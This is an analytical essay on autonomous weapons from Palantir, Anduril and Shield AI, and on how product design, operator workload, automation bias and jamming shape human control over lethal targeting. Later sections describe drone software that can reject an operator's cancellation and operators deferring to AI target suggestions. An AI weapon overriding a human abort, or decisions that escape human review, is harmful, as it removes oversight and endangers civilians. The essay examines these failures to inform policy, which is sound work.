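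Palmer Luckey addressed a general audience in his April 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III* (Luckey, 2025). He imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. He then imagined fleets of autonomous drones, submarines and aircraft defeating the same invasion. He called the ethical implications of AI in war "serious" and moved on to the danger of letting authoritarian states lead.

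Human control came up only afterward, when the interviewer asked about it, but Luckey gave the direct answer that both manifestos lack. "I love killer robots," he replied. He rejected the rule that a robot should never pull the trigger. He thinks people should ask whether each use is ethical and whether someone is "taking responsibility for this use of force".

### Who makes the final decision

Leaders of the three American firms have answered the question rather differently.

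| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Palantir, in written evidence | The final decision "should remain" a human one, with possible narrow exceptions |
| 2023 | Brian Schimpf, Anduril | An operator makes the final call on each target |
| December 2023 | Brandon Tseng, Shield AI | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| April 2025 | Palmer Luckey, Anduril | No general rule against letting AI decide; people must take responsibility |
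| December 2025 | Palmer Luckey, Anduril | Life-and-death decisions call for the best technology, whether or not it is AI |
| March 2026 | Palmer Luckey, Anduril | Elected leaders should set the limits |
| 2026 | Brandon Tseng, Shield AI | The decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision" |
| 2026 | Louis Mosley, Palantir | A human always decides under "the current set-up"; the military sets the policy |

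Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) is the most restrictive of these statements. It describes software that spots a possible target in a satellite image, gathers more data, suggests a weapon and passes everything to a person, who judges whether the attack is necessary and how many civilians it might harm. Palantir doubted that any general-purpose autonomous weapon would be acceptable. It was more open to a weapon that targets only tanks, in certain weather and on certain terrain, but thought that even this might prove unfit for use after years of development.

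Palantir gives up less by taking this position than a drone maker would, because it mainly sells software that helps people decide, but that is no reason to doubt its sincerity.

Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, sounded more detached in a BBC interview that the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished. He was discussing Maven, the targeting software US forces were using in the war with Iran, where they had launched more than 11,000 strikes. Mosley said a human always makes the ultimate decision. When the BBC asked whether hurried officers might rubber-stamp the software's suggestions, he said that was a question for Palantir's military customers, who decide the policy, and that doing so was "not our role."

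In its 2023 written evidence, Palantir described how decisions ought to work and assigned "a great deal of responsibility" to the engineers who build the systems. Mosley described only how decisions work now, but did not withdraw the earlier position. The setting may partly explain the difference, since written evidence leaves room for principles, while an executive being questioned about a war has every reason to emphasize the customer's responsibility.

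Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, moved in the opposite direction, at least in his wording. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, Tseng (2023) quoted Directive 3000.09's standard of appropriate human judgment and said that Shield AI builds its products to that standard. In the 2026 Masters of Scale podcast episode *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, he said that the decision to use lethal force is entirely human and that this is the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO.

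This account of Pentagon policy is imprecise, because the directive allows weapons that select their own targets if senior officials approve them. Tseng's later remarks make his meaning less clear. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, Tseng (2026) warned that any weapon that needs a live video or control link to its operator will become "expensive, useless hardware" when China jams communications around Taiwan.

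The two statements are compatible if the human decision can come before launch, as in Horowitz's example of a missile that searches for its target while out of radio contact. Tseng could say that the officer who ordered the attack made the lethal decision and the weapon carried out the officer's intent. He said something close to this on the podcast. But most people who hear "100% a human decision" will probably imagine somebody looking at the target.

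Anduril's statements seem to have become more permissive, but the evidence for a real change is weak. Schimpf described how operators used one drone, while Luckey discussed what the rules should allow, and both men could have held both views in 2023. Luckey's remark on Fox News in December 2025 is also milder than Thubron's headline, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. Luckey said that life-and-death decisions are too morally fraught for anything less than the best technology, which could mean software that advises a person. His TED answer is better evidence that he would sometimes let the machine decide.

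All three firms leave some room for autonomous weapons, but they differ on which choices need justifying. In 2023, Palantir's default was that a human decides, and it wanted strong reasons for any exception. Luckey would use the best available technology unless there is a reason to refuse it.

### "Authoritarian regimes will"

Luckey told the TED audience that if the United States does not lead in military AI, authoritarian regimes will, and that they won't care about American ethical norms. Tseng has compared the competition to the race for the atomic bomb. Frank Kendall, the former Pentagon purchasing chief, who does not speak for the startups, agrees about the competitive pressure, telling the Bulletin that "when technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted."

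The example of two rival navies shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Each must decide whether its drones will wait for human approval before attacking. Letting them attack at once gives a navy an advantage if its rival's drones wait and avoids a disadvantage if they don't. Each navy therefore drops the approval step whatever it expects the other to do.

The House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) includes evidence from Keith Dear, a former British intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu. He compared war with financial markets, where regulators can limit the damage from runaway algorithms by imposing a tiny delay on every trader. A delay of even a millisecond reportedly costs a trader hundreds of millions of dollars a year if no other trader faces it. In war, nobody can impose the same delay on the enemy.

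But both navies may end up worse off, because neither has gained an advantage and their drones can now start a battle before anyone has time to stop it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is normally a reason to seek an agreement. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told the same committee about a RAND war game in which neither side knew how much the other had delegated to machines. The players felt they had to strike first, and the conflict escalated quickly.

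Supporters of the firms can reply, as Eric Schmidt's AI commission argued in 2021, that an agreement is worthless if nobody can check the software. This is a serious reply, but Tseng has weakened the premise that rivals care nothing for limits. In 2023 he suggested that America's adversaries accept no guardrails on their AI, but in 2026 he said that even they claim to want decisions on lethal force to stay with people. Such claims are easy to make, but a government that makes them presumably thinks that being seen to reject human control would hurt it.

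The rivalry argument is a good reason to buy many drones and to let some of them keep working when jammed. Its users sometimes want it to justify more, but it gives little reason to drop human approval where the radio works and there is time to use it. Palantir made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that commitments to the laws of war rule out "a blank check for technological advancement at all costs".

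### The mine and the school bus

Luckey argues that there is no moral high ground in refusing AI if the result is a mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. The same reasoning applies to unguided shells, which also cannot distinguish between targets.

Dear gave the committee a more rigorous version of the case for autonomy. He would test people and machines in the same simulated situations and count how often each attacks the wrong target or misses the right one. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, he said, it would be unethical not to delegate the decision to it. He added that the parent of a dead soldier or civilian might even sue the Ministry of Defence for relying on a person.

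A weapon can be far more selective than a mine and still attack about as many civilian vehicles as military ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 vehicles use a road in a week and 10 of them are military. An ordinary mine cannot distinguish between them, so 99 percent of the vehicles it might destroy are civilian. If software recognized 95 percent of the military vehicles and mistook only 1 percent of the civilian ones for military, it would attack 9 or 10 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones.

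If a soldier watched through a camera, caught nine out of ten of the software's mistakes and rejected no real targets, only about one civilian vehicle would be hit. Luckey is right that the software does better than the mine, but that doesn't show that it does better alone than with a soldier checking its targets.

Tseng's account of his service suggests how much a soldier's judgment can matter. On the podcast, he said that for every missile US forces fired from a Predator drone, they called off about 25 other strikes because of the risk to civilians, often because nobody knew who was inside a building. This is one veteran's flattering recollection, but if it is roughly right, most of the protection for civilians came from people deciding not to shoot, and a drone that has lost contact with its operators would have to make those decisions itself.

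Sometimes no soldier can watch, because the enemy is jamming the link or the operator has too many targets. In those cases the realistic alternative may be an artillery barrage, as Schmidt's commission warned, and Luckey's comparison is again the right one.

Palantir accepted in its submission that a machine might make fewer errors than a person, but still objected to the change, calling it "a complete shift in kind". A commander who orders an attack has to judge whether the military gain justifies the likely harm to civilians, and a superior can question that judgment later, whereas a machine applies thresholds that somebody set in advance. No test can score a machine on whether destroying one supply truck is worth endangering the family sheltering next to it, because there is no agreed right answer.

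Dear replied that armed forces already delegate such decisions to people. When a soldier acts badly, investigators ask who selected and trained that soldier, and they could similarly examine a machine's training data and orders. This seems a good answer on accountability, since the officer who delegated the decision would remain responsible. It does less to show that a machine can weigh the truck against the family.

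Technical doubts from 2023 now look weaker. Computer Weekly reported in *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* that experts thought AI would probably never be able to handle the context of combat. Palantir cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a warning, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Critics would do better to examine what a particular weapon can do in particular conditions than to assume AI will remain incapable.

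A strike on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran complicates the argument for both sides. It hit a school in Minab and, according to Iranian officials, killed 168 people, including around 110 children. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, published by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, cites a Bloomberg investigation into the planning. Officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

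It is unclear whether Maven had any role in choosing the school. People approved the target, so the strike was not an example of a machine deciding to kill. Someone like Luckey could also argue that better software would have recognized the building. But Palantir had told the Lords that AI gives people more time for critical decisions. That is true only if commanders use the time saved to check targets, and they could just as easily use it to attack more of them.

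### Pandora's box

When journalists warn Luckey against opening Pandora's box, he replies that armed forces opened it long ago. He cites radar-seeking missiles, the Navy's Aegis system, the guns that protect ships at close range and, further back, pit traps. Tseng points to a 1980s anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for and attack Soviet vessels. He calls it arguably the first fully autonomous weapon in service, and says that people were skeptical at first but now generally trust the technology.

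If militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades without the disasters that critics predict, then autonomy alone does not make a weapon unacceptable. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would also cover the guns that defend warships from missiles, and few people want to give those up.

But a gun that defends one ship is a weak precedent for software that could send hundreds of drones to attack. The old weapons looked for things that are fairly easy to recognize, such as an active radar, an incoming missile or a warship at sea. A drone that hunts trucks near a town has a much harder task. Payne told the Lords committee that no human equivalent exists for a swarm of 10,000 drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon's definition should also cover software that commands weapons and directs a force.

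Tseng's example is less reassuring than he suggests. The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat. The Tomahawks it has used many times fly to targets that people chose beforehand, so their record doesn't easily justify trusting a missile that searches for its own target.

Luckey's example of mines is also awkward for his argument, because it suggests that countries can still ban some autonomous weapons already in use. More than 150 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines, largely because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. Luckey could fairly answer that the United States, Russia and China never joined, and that Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because they fear Russia.

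History refutes the claim that no machine has ever chosen a target or ever should. That leaves the case-by-case approach Luckey says he wants, which requires considering what a weapon attacks, where it does so, and how many of them one person commands, and the Phalanx is an easy case on all three counts.

### Leaving it to elected governments

Luckey made a different argument in March 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. He believes such decisions belong "in the hands of the people", Angelo (2026) reports in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*. Luckey said a defense company that goes beyond what the law requires in choosing its customers is asking for a "corporatocracy".

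Voters can't remove Palmer Luckey the way they can remove a president. If the only supplier of the Army's targeting software could forbid a particular use, its board would have a veto over how the country fights. A citizen might welcome one company's veto because it prevents an autonomous weapon, but another company might veto something that citizen supports.

One objection to Luckey's worry is that declining to sell something is different from giving the government orders. The Pentagon can usually buy from another company, and OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply it soon after the Anthropic deal collapsed. The worry is more serious when a supplier is harder to replace. Sankar argues in his manifesto that ordinary contracts can guarantee that a company won't switch off its product in wartime, which is a partial answer. The parties could then settle the limits before the military comes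 to depend on the product.

A second difficulty is that the government has left much of the question open. The directive does not define "appropriate," so the company's engineers have to make the design choices it leaves unsettled. The company can therefore end up making the decision even if its executives sincerely believe it belongs to the government.

The companies also help the government decide. Anduril lobbies, and Luckey co-directs a Pentagon project on the technologies future wars will need. He is entitled to advise officials, but his deference to them means less when he also helps them decide. "The people" have only indirect control, because the directive is a Pentagon policy that a president can have rewritten without a vote in Congress.

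Exports raise a further problem. Tseng said on the podcast that about two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue the previous year came from abroad. The State Department governs these sales, but Tseng acknowledged that some customers have different values and laws and can choose not to tell the company what happens on a mission. American voters therefore have some control over who gets the aircraft, but very little over how a foreign army uses it. Tseng thinks it is better for such countries to align with the United States than with China because the United States can influence them over time, but this reason for selling to them doesn't put elected Americans in charge of the limits.

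Luckey's principle and Tseng's could also conflict. Tseng says it is Shield AI's own policy, as well as the government's, that humans make decisions on lethal force. If the Pentagon lawfully ordered a weapon that made those decisions itself, a company following Luckey's principle would build it, but Shield AI would have to refuse under the policy Tseng describes.

### Demonstration videos

The firms also make their case through promotional videos. *Demonstrating the Future of War*, by Vanderborght and Nadibaidze on the international law blog Opinio Juris, examines videos by Anduril and Palantir and treats them as claims to expert authority as well as advertisements. A company that can show a future war in convincing detail appears to understand that war, and officials may then treat the company as an adviser on what to buy and how to fight.

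The firms make a strategic argument and a moral one. They argue that only an army with masses of cheap autonomous weapons, and software that makes fast and accurate decisions, will win the next war. They also argue that democracies have a duty to lead in military AI because authoritarian states would use it worse. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said of companies like his that "we are the peace activists".

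The firms' videos typically combine digital battle scenes and droning electronic music with engineers or former soldiers explaining the product. In the videos, the software gathers data from everywhere, identifies the enemy and offers the commander a few clear options. An Anduril video from the summer of 2026, which the Bulletin describes, pairs quotations from Roosevelt, Kennedy and Reagan with clips of the company's weapons.

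Vanderborght and Nadibaidze find no civilians or destroyed homes in the demonstration videos. The videos also leave out ways people misuse the software, such as accepting its suggestions without thinking because they are in a hurry. Similarly, ships sink and aircraft fall in Luckey's Taiwan scenario, but none of the island's more than 20 million inhabitants appears.

The omissions matter because they make human control look easy. If every target on the screen really is an enemy launcher, the operator can approve each one with a click and has no reason to hesitate. A more useful demonstration would include an ambulance that the software has mislabeled as a launcher and show whether the operator notices.

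A defender of the firms could say that all advertising leaves things out, that established contractors make glossy videos too, and that generals can tell an animation from a test. Many generals probably can, but legislators and investors, who seldom see a weapon tested, may be less able to.

There is little evidence that the videos have changed officials' minds. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze refer to the companies' "apparent success" with governments and armed forces in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium, but don't identify a decision that a video changed. There is clearer evidence that companies can present demonstrations to officials. The Pentagon accepts video demonstrations as part of a company's pitch under its fast purchasing procedure, and Palantir offered in its submission to the Lords to arrange live demonstrations for the committee.

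In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, presented Maven at Palantir's showcase. His appearance lent the company some of the government's authority, but Stanley may simply have been a satisfied customer. Officials had also watched drones being used in Ukraine for four years, which would have persuaded many of them without any marketing.

Palantir itself asked the Lords committee to consider curbing exaggerated claims through regulation that would require developers to describe their products in "truthful, verifiable, and reproducible" terms and state the conditions in which they work. Under such a rule, a company that showed twenty drones destroying twenty launchers would have to disclose how often the drones had succeeded in trials, in what weather and under how much jamming.

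## How product design sets the amount of human control

A Pentagon directive can require human judgment, but how much judgment a person can exercise depends on the product. An operator knows mainly what the screen shows and has only as much time as the software allows. Engineers have often decided in advance what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps headquarters staff find targets and choose weapons for them. Anduril's Lattice passes instructions to drones and other machines, and Shield AI's Hivemind pilots aircraft.

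### From a detection to a strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how staff would handle it in Maven. A computer-vision model puts a yellow box around the possible launcher, and an analyst checks the label. An officer selects the launcher as a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

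| Step | What software can do | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Mark objects in images and video | Whether the label is right |
| Select | Recommend targets | Whether to attack, given the risk to civilians |
| Assign | Rank the available weapons | Which weapon to use |
| Order | Send the target's details to the weapon | Whether to approve the strike |
| Strike | Steer the weapon and time its arrival | Whether to release it or call it off |
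| Assess | Gather images of the damage | Whether to attack again |

Software could take over any of these steps, but under Directive 3000.09 the second, selecting the target, matters most. As long as a person does that, an army can automate nearly everything else without the directive's extra senior review.

Palantir has described a process close to that limit. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that soldiers in trials approved targets on a phone or tablet, and that the company's software can then connect the sensor to the weapon. In one example from a Palantir representative, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. That pilot can veto the strike but may know little about the target beyond what is in the message. Polly Scully, who leads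 Palantir's British defense business, said a human stays in the loop and the system adapts "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law.

Anduril's Lattice software organizes work into tasks. In *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older version of the documentation, an operator fills in a task's details and presses "Execute Task". The 19 task types include "Strike", mapping, loitering and searching. In a newer guide, *Command agents and operate on tasks*, a task's author can be either a person or software. The guide's example is a reconnaissance task, so it doesn't show software ordering a strike. But the general format accepts both kinds of author, so a military that wants a person to order every strike has to make sure somebody adds that rule.

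With Hivemind, the operator sets a goal and the software works out how to reach it. Willy Logan, then Shield AI's director of engineering, gave an example of such a goal in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Hivemind and V-BAT*: "find a target in this search area." Hivemind would then plot the route and build the mission plan.

In *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako writes that Lattice and Hivemind propose actions but do not independently authorize lethal force. He was discussing the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, and another customer could set up the same software differently. In *The defining capability of intelligent machines*, Shield AI advertises missions with "no comms, no human input required". That is consistent with Mako's description if the mission is reconnaissance or if a person approved the attack before takeoff, but the advertisement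 doesn't specify either.

### Thirty seconds or six

Christian Brose of Anduril argued in Defense One's *New Software Aims to Allow Fewer Troops to Manage More Drones* (2023) that the US military cannot make full use of drones until fewer people can control more of them. According to CSIS, a typical strike in Ukraine takes three to six people per drone.

The more drones one operator supervises, the less time the operator has for each decision. Suppose each drone needs one decision from its operator every ten minutes, such as whether a truck is a military target. An operator of 20 drones then has 30 seconds for each decision, and an operator of 100 drones has six seconds.

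Now suppose that a careful check takes a full minute, so one person can do ten in ten minutes. The operator of 20 drones can check half of the targets properly, and the operator of 100 can check a tenth. With 100 drones, a default setting determines what happens to the other 90 targets, though an official could describe either setting as one person supervising 100 drones. If the software waits for approval, the drones don't attack those targets, but if it attacks unless the operator objects, they attack all 90 without anyone having properly checked them.

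The averages also make the system look better than it is, because targets tend to appear together. If ten drones spot the same convoy at once and the operator spends 30 seconds on each drone's question, the last drone waits four and a half minutes before the operator gets to it.

The Army has a comparable goal. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with technology companies during a series of exercises. The ultimate aim was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That is one every 3.6 seconds. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people each handled separate decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each one. Not all of these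 decisions would be about whom to attack, and some, such as matching a munition to a target, may need only a glance.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, Stanley said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That averages one target about every four minutes, day and night. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and planners may have studied some targets for years.

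Software can speed up analysts' work and still give them more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the collecting in a 100-minute job, the analyst could think for 30 minutes instead of three and still finish more than three times as fast, provided the commander didn't use all the time saved to attack more targets.

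### Deference to the machine

More time helps only if operators are willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite reason to doubt it. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets may defer too readily.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues used simulated drone strikes to test how a robot's advice affects decisions to fire. Participants briefly saw aerial images labeled as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to recall the label on one image and decide whether to fire. A robot gave them random advice. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answers in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

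The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are unsure, but the participants weren't trained soldiers and the images were hard to remember. A specialist looking at a clear picture of a tank might defer much less readily.

Training may help, but perhaps only if there is enough of it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an algorithm (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave similarly, a two-hour introduction to a targeting system could make them worse at catching its mistakes.

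Neither experiment involved Maven, Lattice or Hivemind, and there seems to be no public study of how often their users overrule a wrong suggestion. The Pentagon could easily run one by inserting known errors into an exercise and counting how many the operators catch.

In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

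Stanley wants people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. To catch the machine's, a person needs some independent way to judge the target. Suppose software mislabels 2 percent of targets. If an analyst studies the original images and misses one error in ten, 0.2 percent of targets remain mislabeled. If the analyst sees little more than the software's conclusion and misses nine errors in ten, 1.8 percent remain mislabeled, almost as many as with no human check.

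Designers can improve the operator's review of a target without adding more controls. They could show the original image before the software's label, or display the age of the intelligence beside the target. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly resulted from outdated information. A prominent date might have led someone to recheck the target, although it is unclear what the planners saw on their screens.

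### When the link breaks

So far the operator has had a working connection. Jamming can remove it, and the drone must then follow instructions that somebody wrote in advance. Suppose a drone is flying toward a radar vehicle that an officer chose from a satellite image, and it loses its link four kilometers away. It can do one of three things:

- **Abort.** The drone turns back or crashes somewhere safe. This design treats human approval as something that must remain available until the end. An enemy can then protect the vehicle with a jammer.
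- **Continue on prior orders.** The drone attacks the vehicle the officer chose, much as a fire-and-forget missile would. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could do this, Just Security notes. But nobody can stop the attack if a bus parks next to the vehicle.
- **Choose for itself.** If the vehicle has gone, the drone looks for another one. The officer has now approved a type of target within an area, and the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

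It can be hard to tell whether a drone is attacking a target an officer chose or selecting its own. Suppose an officer chooses a radar vehicle from a satellite image, and the drone finds one 300 meters from that location, which may be the same vehicle. If the software accepts a match within 500 meters, the drone attacks it as the officer's chosen target. If the limit were 20 kilometers, the drone would effectively be selecting its own target. An engineer who sets that distance helps decide whether the weapon is semi-autonomous.

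Jamming is the firms' best technical argument for autonomy. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Lattice to coordinate thousands of uncrewed systems where communications and satellite navigation fail (ASDNews, *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems*, 2024). Remote-controlled drones would be of little use there. But the argument supports the second design much better than the third, since a drone can fly through jamming to a target that a person has already chosen. Jamming doesn't always require autonomy, either. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits their range.

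Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a more flexible design. A weapon would have separate permissions to navigate, track, recommend an attack and carry one out. If its link or sensors failed, it would immediately lose only the permissions that depended on them. It might stop attacking but keep tracking the radar vehicle or relaying its position.

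Oktenli argues that it should be harder for a weapon to regain a permission than to lose it. Suppose a drone loses its link, gives up its permission to fire, and then regains a clear signal for two seconds. If the software restores the permission at once, an enemy can influence when the drone fires by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli would require that the signal stay clear for longer, or that there be independent confirmation or new input from the operator.

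One objection to limiting a drone's authority to attack when it is jammed is that the enemy will jam all the time to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that a weapon with poor information doesn't overcome jamming by keeping full authority to attack. That is right when jamming degrades the drone's information about its target, but less convincing when only the radio has failed and the drone's camera shows the target clearly. Oktenli partly concedes this by allowing that some targets could remain open to attack if several onboard sensors agree.

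### Should the software count as a weapon?

Software at a headquarters could replace the person who chose the radar vehicle in this example. Each drone would then receive its target from outside and would not, on its own, select one. To ensure that such a system still counts as autonomous, CSIS researchers Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any "agent", whether inside a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

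Bondar and Mande argue that the directive already classifies weapons by what a person does, so it shouldn't matter which computer makes the choice. Under their definition, orchestration software that could order strikes by itself would need the same senior reviews and realistic tests as an autonomous drone. They still want American forces to experiment with autonomy sooner, and they warn that Russia is learning from combat while the United States deliberates.

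Louis Mosley said in the BBC interview on MyJoyOnline that Maven only supports human decisions. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, as saying that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. If so, Maven as used today might fall outside the new definition. But the definition depends on what software can do, and Palantir told Janes that a customer can decide how much to automate. Officials would have to decide whether a function counts when it is switched off.

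A second problem is that Bondar and Mande explain their definition too broadly. They write that it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that could include a program that labels satellite images or schedules fuel deliveries. Reviewers who had to examine hundreds of such programs would have less time for the few that assign targets. The formal definition avoids this problem because it requires the software both to select and to engage targets.

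Just Security's commentary would have the Pentagon clarify which systems belong in the existing categories instead of pursuing an overhaul. Clarification might be enough. The directive defines an operator as a person, so when software chooses a drone's target, arguably no operator selected that target. The Pentagon could close this gap by stating that a weapon and the software directing it count as one system.

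*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that defining autonomous weapons won't be enough and that human control should be hardcoded. That seems correct, but officials still need a definition to know which products the requirement covers.

Frequent updates may be the hardest practical problem. A missile's design can stay the same for years, while a company can change targeting software every week. Requiring senior review of every change would keep the software permanently out of date, but requiring none would soon leave the approved version very different from the one in use. The Pentagon would need a rule about which changes require review, such as any change to how the software selects targets or to what happens when the operator does not respond. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a yearly review of the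 directive, which would at least give officials regular chances to adjust such a rule.

### When one supplier sets the defaults

A default matters more when many people use it and few can switch. Marijn Hoijtink and Jasper van der Kist of the University of Antwerp argue that companies such as Anduril and Palantir are copying Silicon Valley's platform businesses. Their paper *Platforms on the Frontline* explains that a platform becomes more useful, and more expensive to leave, as more units and suppliers join it. The paper quotes a description of Anduril's hardware as a "Trojan horse" for getting the company's software into the Pentagon.

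Maven has followed much of this path. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) reports that the Pentagon bought the software without competition for $13 million in May 2023 because it judged Palantir the only suitable supplier. Two years later, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion. The system had more than 20,000 users by then. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Every combatant command now uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026, the Pentagon made it a program of record.

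Tens of thousands of officers are learning to select targets in the order Palantir's screens present them. If a rival product required an estimate of civilian harm before showing the available weapons, the military would have to retrain those officers and reconnect its data sources to adopt it. US forces in the Middle East alone had 179 such sources in 2024. An awkward default could therefore survive for years because replacing it would be too much work. The Pentagon has already had this problem inside Maven, where replacing the AI company Anthropic's language model was slow because it was the only one on the classified system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised never to depend on a single model again.

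There is some evidence against lock-in. According to the Lieber Institute commentary, Anduril's Fury, an uncrewed combat aircraft, switched from Hivemind to Lattice in midair in February 2026 and completed the same mission points with both. The switch was possible because Hivemind follows a government standard for connecting autonomy software to aircraft. Shield AI also offers customers full rights to the autonomy they build with its tools. But exchanging the pilot software on one aircraft is much easier than replacing a system that whole headquarters have learned to use. Programs that follow the same standard may also have different defaults, so two that fly the same route may still behave differently when the communications link breaks.

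CSIS recommends that private companies build the military's orchestration software but that the military own it, as it owns its nuclear weapons. Drone makers now tend to supply their own software, which adds to the confusion for units that use several brands. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could impose a common system, since the memo that Vincent obtained gives it the mission of integrating the forces and industry. Government ownership would make the software's defaults easier to change, but it would not ensure that anyone changed them to increase human control.

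### Logs, boundaries and a cancel button

The same software can add controls that older weapons lacked. An artillery shell carries no record of who fired it, and nobody can call it back. Lattice must record which operator or program created each task and which last updated it, according to Anduril's *Tasks overview*. An investigator could use this record to establish whether a person or a program started an attack.

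The record would be more useful if it also showed how people made decisions. An entry showing that a captain approved a target proves little about whether the captain examined it. If the log showed that the captain approved all 400 targets, spending three seconds on each, a superior would have good reason to intervene. The company could build this quite easily, but a military might not want it, because the same log could embarrass the commander who set the pace.

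Lattice's older documentation also includes zones that a drone must stay inside or keep out of, and zones where it can ditch. A commander could draw a boundary around a hospital and know that every drone had received it. The published examples attach these zones to search tasks, not strikes, although a customer may be able to restrict strikes in other ways. Hivemind uses independent monitors that keep the aircraft within set safety limits even if the main software behaves unexpectedly. Such limits depend on accurate, current information, so a boundary drawn from an old map won't protect a clinic that opened in a school last week.

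Anduril promised operators "greater control" when it introduced the ability to cancel tasks in its notice *Cancel tasks API*. If an operator cancels a task that has not yet gone to a drone, the task ends at once. If it has, the drone's own software can accept or reject the request, depending on what the drone is doing. In the guide's sample rejection, the operator receives a message that the task is already active and cannot be canceled.

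A refusal can be justified, for example when a munition is half a second from impact. But if a strike task worked this way, the drone could refuse an operator's command to abort, under conditions written by whoever connected it to Lattice. A buyer could insist that a drone accept every cancellation it is physically able to carry out. Testers would need access to the drone's software to check this, and Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon always gets the data it needs from companies that treat their systems as proprietary.

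## The written rules on human control and who pressed to change them

A company's engineers can decide whether a drone accepts an order to abort, but the Pentagon decides whether American troops may use the drone, under the policy in Directive 3000.09. The directive's basic standard dates from 2012, when Palantir was the only one of the six firms that existed, and there is little public evidence that any of them has changed it since. President Trump's June 2026 order to rewrite the directive gives them a new opportunity to change the standard.

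### Two rounds of approval

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates three processes that people tend to lump together as "review". Military lawyers judge whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, as they have since 1974. Testers establish what it can do and where it fails. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must also decide whether the weapon meets Directive 3000.09's requirements.

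The Department of Defense requires that senior decision twice, from three officials each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Controls, training and tactics have demonstrably let them do so |
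| Limits on an attack | The weapon will finish within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator | Monitoring is in place to catch changes in the weapon's use, data or surroundings that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy interference |
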